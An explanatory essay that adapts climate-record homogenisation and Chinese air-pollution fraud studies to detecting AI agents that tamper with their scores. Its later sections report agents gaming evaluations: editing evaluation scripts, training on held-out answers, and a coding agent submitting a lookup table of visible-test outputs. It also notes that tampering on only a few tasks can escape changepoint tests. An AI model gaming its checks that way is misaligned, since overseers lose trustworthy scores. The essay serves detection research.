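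The last assumption is that most neighbours are free of breaks around any given date, though they may have breaks at other times. If each station has a break every 15 to 20 years, and the breaks occur at random, a group of 40 neighbours will have one about every five months, so two neighbours will seldom break in the same month. Estimating a break's size only from neighbours with no breaks of their own in the 24 months before and after it would exclude roughly eight of the 40, which leaves more than enough.

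The attribution step depends on this majority. If B, C and D all shifted by the same amount in 1960 and A did not change, the counts would again be three for A and one for each of the others, and the algorithm would wrongly attribute the shift to A.

### Repairing a record and explaining a break

Climatologists can often repair a record through homogenisation without knowing what went wrong. If comparisons with neighbouring stations consistently show that one station's readings jumped by 0.8 °C, a climatologist can correct for the jump whether the cause was a new thermometer, a new site or a felled tree. Someone who suspects an AI agent of tampering also needs to know the cause. The difference series can show that the suspect score changed and the reference scores did not, but the agent may have learned a real skill that the references don't measure.

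Climatologists can treat a real local change as a fault because they usually want to know about the wider climate. Menne and Williams recognise that their step-only adjustments remove local trends, which limits the adjusted data's use in studying the effects of land-use change. Automatically correcting agents' scores would have the same drawback, because it would pull an unusually fast learner's scores back towards those of its references.

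Errors in individual records also matter more for agents than for regional climate averages. In a national temperature average, a correction that is too large at one station can offset one that is too small at another. Domonkos concludes that pairwise comparison tends to give the most accurate regional trends, while averaged references give better results for individual stations. Developers investigating tampering usually need to judge one agent or one training run, so they can't rely on errors cancelling out across many records.

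## How reliable are these methods on climate records where the breaks are known?

Climatologists test these methods on simulated station networks with breaks inserted at known dates, because nobody has a complete list of the artificial breaks in a real temperature record. They can score a method by whether the corrected data give the right trend for the region, or by whether it found the right breaks at the right stations. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and anyone who wants to accuse a particular agent of tampering needs a method that gets individual breaks right.

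### A blind test

Venema, Mestre and colleagues (2012), in *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data*, describe a blind test that anyone could enter. Venema generated the data alone, and participants learned where the breaks were only after the deadline. The temperature analysis used 15 networks of 5, 9 or 15 stations, each with a century of monthly values that imitated real European records. Each station had about five breaks. Break sizes followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, so many breaks were very small. In some networks, 30% of the stations had a break at the same time. The data also contained gaps, outliers, slow local drifts and a random climate trend shared by the whole network.

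Participants submitted 25 sets of corrected records. The table compares six of them with the uncorrected data.

| Method | Breaks found | False alarms (share of break-free years) | Error in station trends (°C per century) | Error in network-average trends (°C per century) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| MASH (several references) | 63% | 9% | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| PRODIGE (pairs, combined by an analyst) | 39% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
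| ACMANT (averaged reference, exact search) | 50% | 3% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Menne and Williams's pairwise algorithm | 34% | under 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| SNHT (averaged reference) | 12% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Test on each record alone | 21% | 1% | 2.52 | 1.15 |

The false alarm rates look low because they are rates per year. A station with five breaks in a century has 95 other years in which a false alarm can occur. ACMANT would find two or three of the five breaks and report about three false ones, so roughly half of the breaks it reports would be wrong. The pairwise algorithm would find fewer than two, but at least three-quarters of its reports would be right. Some false alarms are real breaks with the wrong date, because the scoring matched breaks by calendar year and counted a break dated a year late as both a miss and a false alarm. MASH's false alarm rate is also inflated because MASH looks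 for breaks in each calendar month separately and can report the same break several times.

Venema and colleagues judged the best methods overall to be MASH, PRODIGE and the Craddock method, in which an analyst compares pairs of stations by eye. All three allow for breaks in the reference series. One Craddock entry, which covered half of the stations, found 60% of the breaks with a false alarm rate of 3%. Results also depended on the user's skill. The developers of MASH reduced the error in monthly station temperatures by 37%, while one first-time MASH user increased it by 9% on the stations they processed.

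The number of breaks a method found was a poor guide to how well it corrected the trends. ACMANT found more breaks than PRODIGE but left twice the error in station trends, and its network-average trends were less accurate than those in the uncorrected data. The SNHT entry found only about one break in eight, yet removed almost 40% of the error in station trends, presumably because it found the largest breaks. Venema and colleagues therefore advise against judging methods by detection scores alone. That advice is useful for estimating how much a region has warmed, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular break is real.

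The developer of ACMANT later submitted an improved version, which had smaller errors in network-average trends than every blind entry except one that covered a single network. By then the answers were public, and the developer had used the benchmark data to optimise the method, so it could perform worse on new data.

The entry that tested each record alone more than doubled the trend errors. It was the only entry of its kind, and the artificial climate sometimes had strong, curved trends that may have made the task harder. But scores from training runs have such trends too, so a developer with no reference series would be working under similar conditions.

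The methods did much worse on rainfall than on temperature. Even MASH, which found the most breaks, found only 26% of them, and no method meaningfully improved the monthly network averages. Neighbouring rain gauges are less closely correlated than neighbouring thermometers.

The breaks that the methods detected in real temperature records were smaller than those they detected in the benchmark's artificial records, with a standard deviation of 0.72 °C instead of 0.94 °C. This suggests that the detection rates in the table are too high for real data, although the real stations were slightly better correlated with their neighbours, which should make breaks easier to detect.

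### Breaks that mostly go the same way

Breaks with no preferred direction largely cancel out in a regional average, but the effect of a network-wide change of thermometer does not. Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012), in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, tested the pairwise algorithm on eight artificial versions of the US network built from climate model output. Thorne designed the errors and kept them secret from Williams and Menne, who had developed the algorithm. They ran the standard algorithm and 100 variants with randomly chosen settings, such as the number of neighbours and the significance level, and scored them on the national trend.

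In the version without breaks, no variant noticeably changed the national trend. When the breaks were large but had no preferred direction, the corrected trends clustered around the true one. Four versions contained breaks that mostly produced false warming, including a change that affected 70% of stations within seven years. In all four, every variant moved the national trend in the right direction, and in one, the standard algorithm removed more than 95% of the error.

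The corrections fell well short in the hardest version, which had about ten breaks per station, most of them small and many in the same direction. Williams and colleagues give two likely reasons. The breaks that the algorithm misses tend to go in the same direction as those it finds, so part of the bias stays in the data. Missed breaks at neighbouring stations also distort the estimated sizes of the breaks it finds. According to the blog post *What does statistical homogenization tell us about the underestimated global warming* (2020), homogenisation can also be expected to leave some of the error in network-wide trends.

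On the real US records, all the variants raised the 1979–2010 trend in daily maximum temperatures, from 0.11 °C per decade in the raw data to between 0.15 and 0.30 °C. Williams and colleagues think the standard correction is probably still too small. Estimates of how much an agent has inflated its score would also tend to be too small if the agent tampered in many small steps and the references contained undetected tampering of the same kind.

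In *Homogenization of monthly series of temperature and precipitation*, Guijarro, López and colleagues report the results of MULTITEST, a Spanish project that compared publicly available programs on hundreds of randomly generated networks. Most of the networks had ten stations with 60 years of data. The study measured errors in the corrected series and did not report detection or false alarm rates. In a temperature test with breaks of random number, size and seasonal pattern, the uncorrected data had an average error of 0.82 °C. ACMANT reduced this to 0.34 °C, a program called Climatol to 0.39 °C, and the pairwise algorithm to 0.48 °C. Testing each record alone increased the error to 1.07 °C.

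ACMANT and Climatol did best in almost all the tests. Their developers, Domonkos and Guijarro, were among the study's authors, although every program ran on the same data, mostly with its default settings. The pairwise algorithm was at a disadvantage because the study used an outdated version, and because the algorithm applies the same correction all year while many inserted breaks varied with the season.

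The ranking changed when breaks in the same direction affected many stations within a decade. Most methods still worked well when 40% of the stations were affected, but at 70% and 100% the pairwise methods did better than ACMANT and Climatol, whose averaged references included much of the shift. Comparing stations within a network cannot reveal a shift they all share, so Guijarro and colleagues recommend adding references from outside the network, such as stations in a neighbouring country.

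### Comparison with better thermometers

In 2001, the US weather agency NOAA began building the Climate Reference Network, partly in response to criticism of its older stations. The network's 114 stations in the contiguous United States are at rural sites far from buildings, and each has three calibrated temperature sensors. In *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization*, Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues used these stations to check the pairwise algorithm's corrections for January 2004 to August 2015. They first reran the algorithm without the reference stations, so that the corrections could not depend on the data used to check them.

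They then compared 651 pairs, each with an older station and a reference station within 100 miles. The corrections brought the trends at the older stations much closer to those at the reference stations and reduced the differences among the older stations to about the level found within the reference network. Yet the national average barely changed, because the breaks in those years had no strong common direction, so someone looking only at that average would have seen almost none of the improvement in individual records.

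One error remained. Daily maximum temperatures rose more slowly at the older stations than at the reference stations, and the corrections removed only a little of this gap. Hausfather and colleagues suspect the instruments caused it, because it appeared at many station pairs across the country. The reference stations use fans to draw air past their sensors, while most of the older stations do not. If this is the cause, comparing the older stations with one another could not have exposed the error, because nearly all of them had the same fault.

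### When breaks are small compared with the noise

A test can correctly detect that a record contains breaks but put them in the wrong places. In the earlier example with 40 checkpoints, T was 14.4 at the true break and 8.6 five checkpoints before it, so the wrong date would also pass the test at the 5% level. On average, T at a randomly chosen date would be almost 40% of its value at the true break.

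The problem gets worse when a record has several breaks. Lindau and Venema (2018), in *The joint influence of break and noise variance*, show that randomly placed breaks can explain about half of the variance that the true breaks cause. If the noise is large, a search for the best set of dates may choose dates mainly because they fit the noise, and pick up about half of the break variance by accident. The total variance explained is then higher than expected for a record without breaks, so the method reports breaks, but many of them at the wrong dates.

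Lindau and Venema tested a modern search method on simulated difference series. When the break signal was half as large as the noise, a ratio they consider realistic for monthly temperatures, the method did no better than picking break dates at random. Raising the penalty for each extra break did not help, because it doesn't move the remaining breaks to the right dates.

Averaging monthly values into annual ones makes the signal more than three times as large relative to the noise, but leaves only a twelfth as many values. Climatologists can't ignore small breaks either. In 316 pairs of German stations, Lindau and Venema found trend differences that imply an error of about 0.4 °C per century at a typical station, compared with global warming of about 1 °C per century.

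Autocorrelation causes further errors. Chan and colleagues inserted 8,142 breaks into artificial records for US stations and counted a detection as correct if it fell within a year of the true date. With independent noise, the pairwise algorithm found 6,334 breaks, or 78%, and raised 573 false alarms, so 92% of the breaks it reported were real. With a correlation of 0.4 between successive values, it found 5,715 and raised 1,972 false alarms, so 74% of the reported breaks were real. Adjusting the critical value for autocorrelation removed 930 of those false alarms with almost no loss of correct detections. Averaged over different levels of autocorrelation, a version that replaced SNHT with a search over whole sets of breaks found 3% more breaks than the adjusted SNHT and raised 60% fewer false alarms.

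Even the 70% detection rate under strong autocorrelation is about twice the 34% that the pairwise algorithm achieved in the blind test. Chan and colleagues inserted somewhat larger breaks, allowed a year's error in the date, and used a dense national network, while each station in the blind test had between 4 and 14 neighbours. A developer therefore can't assume that a test will have the same power on agents' scores as it had in a climate study. To measure that power, the developer would have to insert artificial jumps into real score records and count how many the test finds.

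### A reliable average from uncertain breaks

Chan and colleagues also applied their two revised algorithms to real records from almost 28,000 stations worldwide. The version with the adjusted SNHT corrected about 69,000 breaks and the other about 56,000, but both raised the global land warming trend since 1880 by 0.17 °C per century. The annual corrections from the two versions typically differed by 0.02 °C for the global average and by 0.26 °C for a single grid box of 5 degrees by 5 degrees.

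Global datasets from different research groups agree less closely. For land temperatures between 1880 and 1940, NOAA's dataset is on average 0.02 °C cooler than Berkeley Earth's and 0.14 °C cooler than the one from the UK's Climatic Research Unit (CRU). As a result, estimates of the warming from 1880–1900 to 2010–2022 range from 1.50 °C for CRU's dataset to 1.70 °C for NOAA's. Chan and colleagues estimate 1.65 °C, and suggest that CRU's figure may be lower because its dataset relies on corrections by national and regional bodies instead of one global algorithm. All the groups find strong warming, and their estimates differ by about an eighth of the total.

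Someone who accuses an agent of tampering can't average out the errors this way. Suppose a developer has 1,000 score records, 20 of which contain tampering, and uses a test with 60% power and a 5% false alarm rate. The test will flag 12 of the 20 tampered records and 49 of the 980 others, so only about one in five of its 61 alarms will be right.

On weather stations, almost every alarm from the same test would be correct. In the blind benchmark, the average break rate varied between two and eight per century from station to station, so about 98% of stations would have had at least one break. Among 1,000 such stations, the test would raise 588 correct alarms and one false one. Its power and false alarm rate would be the same as before, but 980 of the records would contain a break instead of 20. For AI agents, nobody yet knows what share of score records contain tampering, so a developer can't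 calculate what share of the alarms would be correct.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more tampered records. For a simple test with normally distributed noise, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would also lower the power from 60% to about 25%. The developer would then catch about five of the 20 tampered records and get about five false alarms. Collecting more data works better. With four times as many independent evaluations per record, the developer could set the false alarm rate at 0.1% and still catch about 15 of the 20, with only one false alarm.

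If more evaluations are too expensive, the original test can still narrow the search. The 61 flagged records contain 12 of the 20 cases of tampering, so someone who reads the agents' logs for those 61 will find tampering about ten times as often as someone who picks records at random.

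## Have such tests caught people who tampered with the stations they were judged by?

Researchers have found strong evidence of widespread falsification in Chinese cities' pollution readings by checking them against satellite data, American embassy monitors and neighbouring stations. The same tests are much less reliable for showing that a particular city cheated or that a particular hour's reading was false. For years, city officials' chances of promotion depended partly on these readings, which their own environmental bureaus collected and reported. Weather observers, by contrast, gain little from a false thermometer reading, so nobody tried to hide most of the breaks in climate records.

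### What officials stood to gain

From 2001 to 2010, 113 Chinese cities reported a daily air pollution index that ran from 0 to 500. A day with an index below 100 counted as a "blue-sky day". As Ghanem and Zhang (2013) explain in *Effortless Perfection*, air quality made up 20% of a city's yearly environmental grade. From 2006, a city with automated monitors received all 20 points if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days, and none if the share was below 30%. In between, the formula was

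points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 30%) / 55%

Each extra blue-sky day was therefore worth about 0.1 points. A day with an index of 99 earned as much as a day at 40, but a day at 101 earned nothing. Over the decade, blue-sky days averaged 84.6% of all days, almost exactly the target.

Bureaus could easily improve their figures because the central government did not validate the data they sent. A bureau could record a lower number, or it could leave out the worst hours and blame faulty equipment, since a daily average of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) required only 12 hours of readings. PM10 was the reason about 74% of the failing days missed the blue-sky standard.

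### Too many days just under the limit

If officials lower the figure only on days slightly above the limit, the record will contain too many days just below it and too few just above. Ghanem and Zhang tested for this gap with confidential data on daily concentrations. Their test draws a histogram, fits a smooth curve to each side of the limit separately, and compares the heights of the two curves where they reach it:

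θ = ln(height just above the limit) − ln(height just below it)

Suppose accurate readings would give a city 40 days with an index of 96–100 and 38 days with 101–105. Then θ is about ln(38/40), or −0.05. If officials move 19 of the 38 days below the limit, the counts become 59 and 19, and θ falls to about −1.1.

The test relies on nobody being able to control air pollution precisely. A city that needs more blue-sky days can close factories in December to get more days below the limit. But the weather will still scatter daily readings on both sides of the limit, so honest efforts should not produce a sudden drop in the number of days just above it.

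Ghanem and Zhang found a significant gap in 61 cities, or 55%, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. When they repeated the test at other concentrations, where officials had nothing to gain, the gaps almost disappeared. They also found gaps for sulphur dioxide in 23% of cities, which fits the incentive less well because that pollutant caused only 9% of the failing days. Some bureaus may have falsified those readings too.

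To learn when officials misreported, they compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar visibility, wind, temperature and rainfall. The visibility figures came from weather stations, whose staff had no stake in the pollution index. In nine pairs, the two cities' indices differed by more than chance would explain under at least some conditions, mostly when visibility was high and the wind was light. Residents are less likely to doubt a good figure on a clear day, and in calm air a city can't rely on the wind to remove its pollution. This suggests officials misreported mainly when people were least likely to notice. However, a difference between two cities doesn't show which of them misreported, and a real geographical difference that appears only in calm weather would produce the same result.

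The threshold test also fails if a bureau subtracts the same amount from every reading, because the whole histogram then moves to the left and no gap appears.

### A jump on the day reporting became automatic

It became possible to test for steady underreporting when cities connected their monitors to a system that sends readings to the central government in real time, instead of having the bureaus report them. Most cities connected by January 2013 or January 2014. For *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) collected the exact date each of 123 cities, with 654 stations in total, connected. The instruments and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so an honest city's figures should not have changed when it connected.

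The team fitted separate lines to the readings before and after the switch and measured the jump between them, allowing for season and weather. This is a changepoint test with a date known in advance, so it doesn't need the higher critical value that a search over all dates requires. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), which is 35% of the average level after the switch. The jump was about six times its standard error, and about two would have been enough for statistical significance. At one station in Zhuzhou, readings had averaged about 11 µg/m³ and hardly varied, then became several times higher and changed with the seasons.

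Worse air could also have caused the jump, since many cities switched on the same day and one spell of national smog could have affected them all. To check, Greenstone and colleagues used a satellite measure of how much sunlight the particles in the air block as a reference series. It showed no jump. The estimate was −0.005, with a standard error of 0.021, compared with an average of about 0.56, so a rise of more than about 7% would be hard to reconcile with the data. Two alternative versions of the analysis found a statistically significant rise, but only of about 4–6%. The monitors at American consulates also showed no significant jump.

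Cities could also have timed their switch to hide tampering. The government set deadlines but allowed cities to switch earlier, and half of the first group and 14% of the second did. Switching just before a seasonal fall in pollution would partly conceal the jump. The team therefore repeated the test on the 84 cities that switched on their deadline, because those cities probably did not choose their date for this purpose. The jump was 57 µg/m³, larger than in the full sample, and the satellite measure again showed no jump.

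As a further check, they compared cities that switched on 1 January 2013 with cities that waited until 1 January 2014. Reported PM10 was roughly 25–35% higher in the first group throughout 2013, although the estimate for the last six months was less certain. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. This fits the incentive, since PM10 determined the overall index more than 90% of the time.

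The results for individual cities are less certain. The team tested 74 cities whose data had no long gaps, and 33 of them had a statistically significant upward jump, compared with about two expected by chance. The jump exceeded 75 µg/m³ in 12 cities. But the estimate was not positive in somewhat under 30% of the cities. Officials had no reason to overstate pollution, so any falls show how far ordinary changes in the air can move the estimate for one city. Such changes could also explain some of the smaller jumps among the 33.

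Ghanem and Zhang's threshold test gave stronger evidence of manipulation in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found larger jumps at automation in poorer ones. The two tests may have detected different kinds of manipulation. Reporting 99 instead of 102 on a few days a month produces a clear gap at the limit but hardly changes the average. Beijing had a clear gap in the years up to 2010, yet readings at one of its stations barely changed when reporting became automatic.

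The jump shows when the underreporting ended, not when it began. If the central government had never changed the system, a bureau that understated every reading by a third would have produced no jump.

### Tampering that lasts a few hours

Automatic reporting made it harder to change a reading after the instrument produced it. The new system also automatically compares nearby stations and raises an alert when their readings disagree. But officials could still interfere with the instrument itself.

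In 2016, police in the city of Xi'an detained officials over suspected tampering with an air quality monitor on a university rooftop. Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors* reports that the station manager had kept a key to the building and a record of the computer passwords, and that a staff member blocked the sampling device with cotton wool. The central monitoring authorities noticed abnormally low readings and sent an inspector, but somebody erased the security videos before the inspector arrived. Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports five arrests and adds that China's top court and prosecutors made such tampering a crime that December. The low readings prompted the inspection, but it took the inspection and a police investigation to establish what had happened.

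The Xi'an officials sometimes removed the cotton when the readings became suspiciously low and put it back when pollution rose. A changepoint test is poor at finding this intermittent tampering because it looks for a lasting change. If officials lower the readings by 100 µg/m³ for 20 hours in a two-month record of 1,440 hours, the average falls by only 1.4 µg/m³. An AI agent that tampers on only a few of its tasks could escape the test in the same way.

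Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, rejected changepoint tests because they suspected that officials understated pollution for short periods when the air was very bad, since permanent changes would be easier to detect. They also pointed out that a lasting change could come from a badly maintained or replaced instrument.

Such innocent explanations are a serious problem in this network. In *A homogenized daily in situ PM2.5 concentration dataset* (2020), Bai, Li and colleagues used the climatologists' approach to compare each Chinese monitor's record with a reference series built from nearby stations. They found at least one break in 719 of 1,262 five-year records, or 57%, so anyone who treated every break as falsification would have accused the operators of more than half of these stations. Bai and colleagues suspected poor calibration and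 changes of instrument, but they could not verify the cause of each break without metadata.

### One adjustment for every hour

Turiel and Kaufmann used a method called impulse indicator saturation, which looks for single hours that don't fit. They compared official stations in five cities with the monitor at the American embassy or consulate there, from January 2015 to June 2017. The pollutant was PM2.5, particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. For each hour, they averaged the city's official stations, giving more weight to those nearer the American monitor, and fitted the model

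embassy reading = a + b × official reading + impulse + noise

An impulse is an adjustment that applies to only one hour. The method starts with a possible impulse for every hour in the record. It can't estimate them all at once because there would be more unknowns than readings, so it tries them in blocks, keeps the statistically significant ones, and tests those together. The impulses that remain mark the hours when the usual relation between the two monitors did not hold.

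Across all five cities, a was 4.4 and b was 1.016. If the official stations averaged 200 µg/m³, the model would predict about 208 at the embassy. If the embassy monitor read 300, the method would probably assign that hour an impulse of about +92. A positive impulse means that the official figure was lower than expected. At the chosen 1% significance level, about one hour in 100 should show an impulse by chance.

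| City | Impulses expected by chance | Impulses found | Share that were positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 208 | 310 | 64% |
| Shenyang | 201 | 293 | 79% |
| Shanghai | 196 | 189 | 49% |
| Guangzhou | 203 | 273 | 68% |
| Chengdu | 204 | 325 | 73% |

Every city except Shanghai had significantly more impulses than chance would produce, and most impulses were positive. Positive impulses were more common when the embassy readings were high. In the most polluted hours with positive impulses, the official figures were 18% to 41% below the American ones.

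In total, the method found 1,390 impulses, where chance would give about 1,010. Even if tampering caused all of the excess, nearly three-quarters of the impulses would be false alarms, and the method can't separate them from the rest. It could show that a city's record as a whole looks suspicious, but it would be weak evidence of tampering at a particular hour.

### Checks on honest and dishonest stations

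Turiel and Kaufmann checked whether the method raises too many false alarms by applying it to five pairs of neighbouring stations in Taiwan, where they had no reason to suspect misreporting. The proportion of impulses was close to the expected 1% in every pair, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Turiel and Kaufmann also tried their method on two cities where the Chinese environment ministry had caught people tampering. In September and October 2017, the heads of the environmental bureaus in Xinyu and Xinyang hired people to interfere with one station in each city. The tampering included stuffing cotton into the sensors and spraying them with mist. Turiel and Kaufmann compared each affected station with the other stations in its city over three years, divided into 18 two-month periods. In the period of known tampering, the method found 106 impulses in Xinyu, against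 about 71 expected, and 93 in Xinyang, against about 57. In both cities, this was the strongest signal of the 18 periods.

The method also found too many impulses in four of the ten earlier periods in Xinyu and three of the ten in Xinyang. It found no significant excess in any of the seven periods after the ministry caught the officials. Turiel and Kaufmann conclude that the tampering started well before September 2017 and stopped once the officials were punished. That is plausible, but nobody has confirmed the earlier tampering, so some of the seven earlier signals could be false alarms. The ministry also did not release the exact hours of the known tampering, so outsiders cannot check whether the impulses match those hours.

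### Did the falsification end in 2012?

Two earlier studies had concluded that large Chinese cities stopped misreporting when the new system arrived. Stoerk (2016), in *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, used Benford's law, which states that in many kinds of data about 30% of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Beijing's official figures fitted the law poorly until the end of 2012 and closely from 2013, while the fit of the American embassy's figures did not change. Liang and colleagues (2016) compared hourly PM2.5 readings from 2013 to 2015 in the same five cities that Turiel and Kaufmann later studied, and found that the official readings were not lower than the American ones.

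These findings conflict less than they seem to. The impulses that Turiel and Kaufmann found amount to less than 0.2 µg/m³ when averaged over all 101,245 hours. A comparison of overall levels would miss a difference that small, and a few hundred altered hours would hardly change how often each digit appears. Routine underreporting may well have ended in these cities in 2012, while occasional tampering continued.

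Turiel and Kaufmann suggest that officials tampered to lower their city's annual average, which had replaced blue-sky days as the main target. But lowering it by 0.2 µg/m³ would have helped very little, unless there was also a lot of tampering too slight for the method to detect.

Criminal cases show that tampering continued in some places. Turiel and Kaufmann note that in early 2018 the environment ministry reported that officials in seven cities had falsified readings in 2017. These cases are stronger evidence than the impulses because police or prosecutors can establish that a sensor contains cotton without a statistical test, but they don't show whether anyone tampered with stations in Beijing or Chengdu.

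### When the reference is across town

The American monitors usually stood in the centre of a city, while the official ones were spread around it. A steady difference between the two doesn't affect the test, because the model's a and b account for it. But if the wind changes, or traffic fumes drift past one monitor, the difference can change for an hour or two, as it would with short-lived tampering.

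Averaging the official stations makes the problem worse. If a cloud of smoke raises the embassy reading by 90 µg/m³, the hour may get a positive impulse. If the same cloud passes over one of ten equally weighted official stations, their average rises by only 9, which is probably too little to produce a negative impulse. Local smoke could therefore produce more positive impulses than negative ones even if every official were honest. The Taiwanese check doesn't rule this out because it compared single stations with each other. Shanghai's results count somewhat against this explanation, since the same kind of comparison produced no excess there.

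The link between impulses and heavy pollution is also weaker evidence of tampering than it looks. A positive impulse marks an hour when the embassy reading was unusually high compared with the official one, and such hours will tend to have high embassy readings whether or not anybody tampered. The evidence would be more convincing if the polluted hours were identified with a third monitor that wasn't used to find the impulses.

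A second instrument on the same roof as the official one would remove most of these doubts. The reference stations in Xinyu and Xinyang were also elsewhere in each city, and the ministry settled the question there by investigating.

### Contracts for the firms that run the monitors

In 2016, the central government transferred the operation of nearly 1,500 stations from city bureaus to six private firms. It paid the firms itself, but cities could still hire them for other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examines these contracts among pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point. The chance that a city gave a contract in a given quarter to the firm running its monitors rose by about 17 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase was concentrated in cities whose Communist Party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

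After a city signed its first such contract, the readings from its stations fell by between 3.3% and 5%, depending on the measure. A satellite-based estimate of PM2.5 within 10 kilometres of each station did not change significantly. The two series had moved together in the months before the contract and diverged immediately afterwards. The test amounts to looking for a break in the difference between them at a date known from contract records. Fisman and colleagues conclude that the firms reported lower pollution in return for business.

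Another possible explanation is that the city cleaned the air only around the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, found that cities did this after reporting became automatic. Pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away, while the effect on the city as a whole was small and not statistically significant. The difference was larger in cities that had manipulated their data under the old system. Spraying water at a sensor is measurement tampering, but restricting traffic near it is not, because the instrument correctly records cleaner air. Both would make the station's reading a poor guide to the air in the rest of the city.

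A satellite average over a 10-kilometre radius could easily miss such a clean-up. A 3-kilometre radius covers only 9% of that area, so a 3.2% fall inside it would lower the wider average by about 0.3%. Fisman and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. After the contracts, penalties for air pollution became less common for factories within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. A city trying to clean the air around its monitors would probably do the opposite, although it could instead have washed the streets or kept lorries away.

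## What can serve as a neighbour for an AI agent's score?

A good reference for an agent's score rises when the agent gets better at the task and doesn't change when the agent tampers with its score. Neighbouring weather stations usually meet both conditions because they have similar weather but separate instruments. AI developers have four main candidates: the same metric recomputed outside the agent's reach, hidden tests of the same work, several measurements of one outcome, and other agents' scores on the same task. The recomputed metric comes closest to meeting both conditions, while other agents' scores often fail both.

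### The same metric, recomputed out of reach

The American monitors in China stood across town from the official ones, so a difference in readings caused by local smoke could look like tampering. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping a clean copy of the scoring program and running it on the agent's finished work, so that both scores measure the same thing.

Atinafu tested this arrangement with agents that build machine-learning models to predict credit risk, recognise images or judge the sentiment of sentences. In each episode, the agent gets a fresh folder containing the data, a training script and an evaluation script, all of which it can edit. The harness then compares the metric from the folder's evaluation script with the one a reference program computes from the same trained model.

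A scripted attacker raised the reported metric in all 120 episodes with each of two language models. When the harness took the score from an external copy of the reference program, tampering with the evaluation script never affected the score. Two ordinary agents had instructions to improve the metric but none to tamper. They edited the evaluation in exactly half of their episodes with each language model, so one agent may have done it every time and the other never. The models were small and old, so this figure is weak evidence about current agents.

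The reported metric and the recomputed one should be equal, so comparing them is a much more powerful test than comparing two weather stations. One pair of numbers can be enough to detect tampering, without a long series to average out the noise. The comparison can also reveal tampering that began at the first checkpoint, which a changepoint test on a difference series would miss.

Small mismatches can still occur without tampering. Atinafu ran a control agent that changed nothing, and the two metrics disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. If agents tampered in 1% of episodes, mismatches at the combined rate would produce four or five false alarms for every real case. Atinafu therefore labels a mismatch inconclusive unless changed evaluation code or the file-access logs also indicate interference.

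Recomputing the metric also fails to detect cheating that leaves the measurement intact, such as training the model on the held-out answers. When Atinafu protected the evaluation but not the held-out data, the scripted attacker still succeeded this way in every episode.

A developer who can recompute the metric every time can use the result as the score, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with the other copy. For ordinary agents, this protection increased the median running time by about 25–31%. If the clean measurement is much more expensive, for example because it needs a human expert, the developer can check a random sample. An agent that tampers in 5% of its attempts has a 95% chance of being caught at least once in 59 checks, provided each check detects any tampering present.

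### Hidden tests beside visible ones

Hidden tests check the agent's work on cases it has never seen. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 programming tasks around this comparison, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The "reward hacking gap" is

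gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of the gaps were large. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of roughly 43–48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding software searched for solutions. Large gaps were more common in larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size only weakly predicted the gap in any one run.

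The clearest case of cheating came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. Codex had not changed the tests, so the lookup table would also have scored 97% on a clean copy of them.

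Comparing all three scores gives more information than either comparison alone:

| What the agent did | Reported score | Visible tests, rerun from a clean copy | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | High | High | High |
| Edited the visible tests | High | Low | Low |
| Stored the answers to the visible tests | High | High | Low |
| Wrote features that don't work together | High | High | Low |
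| Found the answers to both sets of tests | High | High | High |

The third and fourth rows have the same scores, although only the third involves cheating. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as evidence of gaming, but when they examined the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but failed in combination. One database program that failed in this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

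The SpecBench paper also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. The tests used to develop it contained only valid programs.

Real improvement in the agent can therefore change its visible and hidden test scores by different amounts. Suppose each feature works with probability p, independently of the others, and each visible test needs one feature while each hidden test needs three. On average, the agent will pass a share p of the visible tests and p³ of the hidden ones, so the gap is p − p³. As an honest agent improves from p = 0.2 to p = 0.6, the gap doubles from 19 to 38 points. It then shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. A changepoint test on the gap could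 report a break even though the agent had not cheated. To avoid this, a developer would need records from honest runs that show how large a gap to expect at each visible score.

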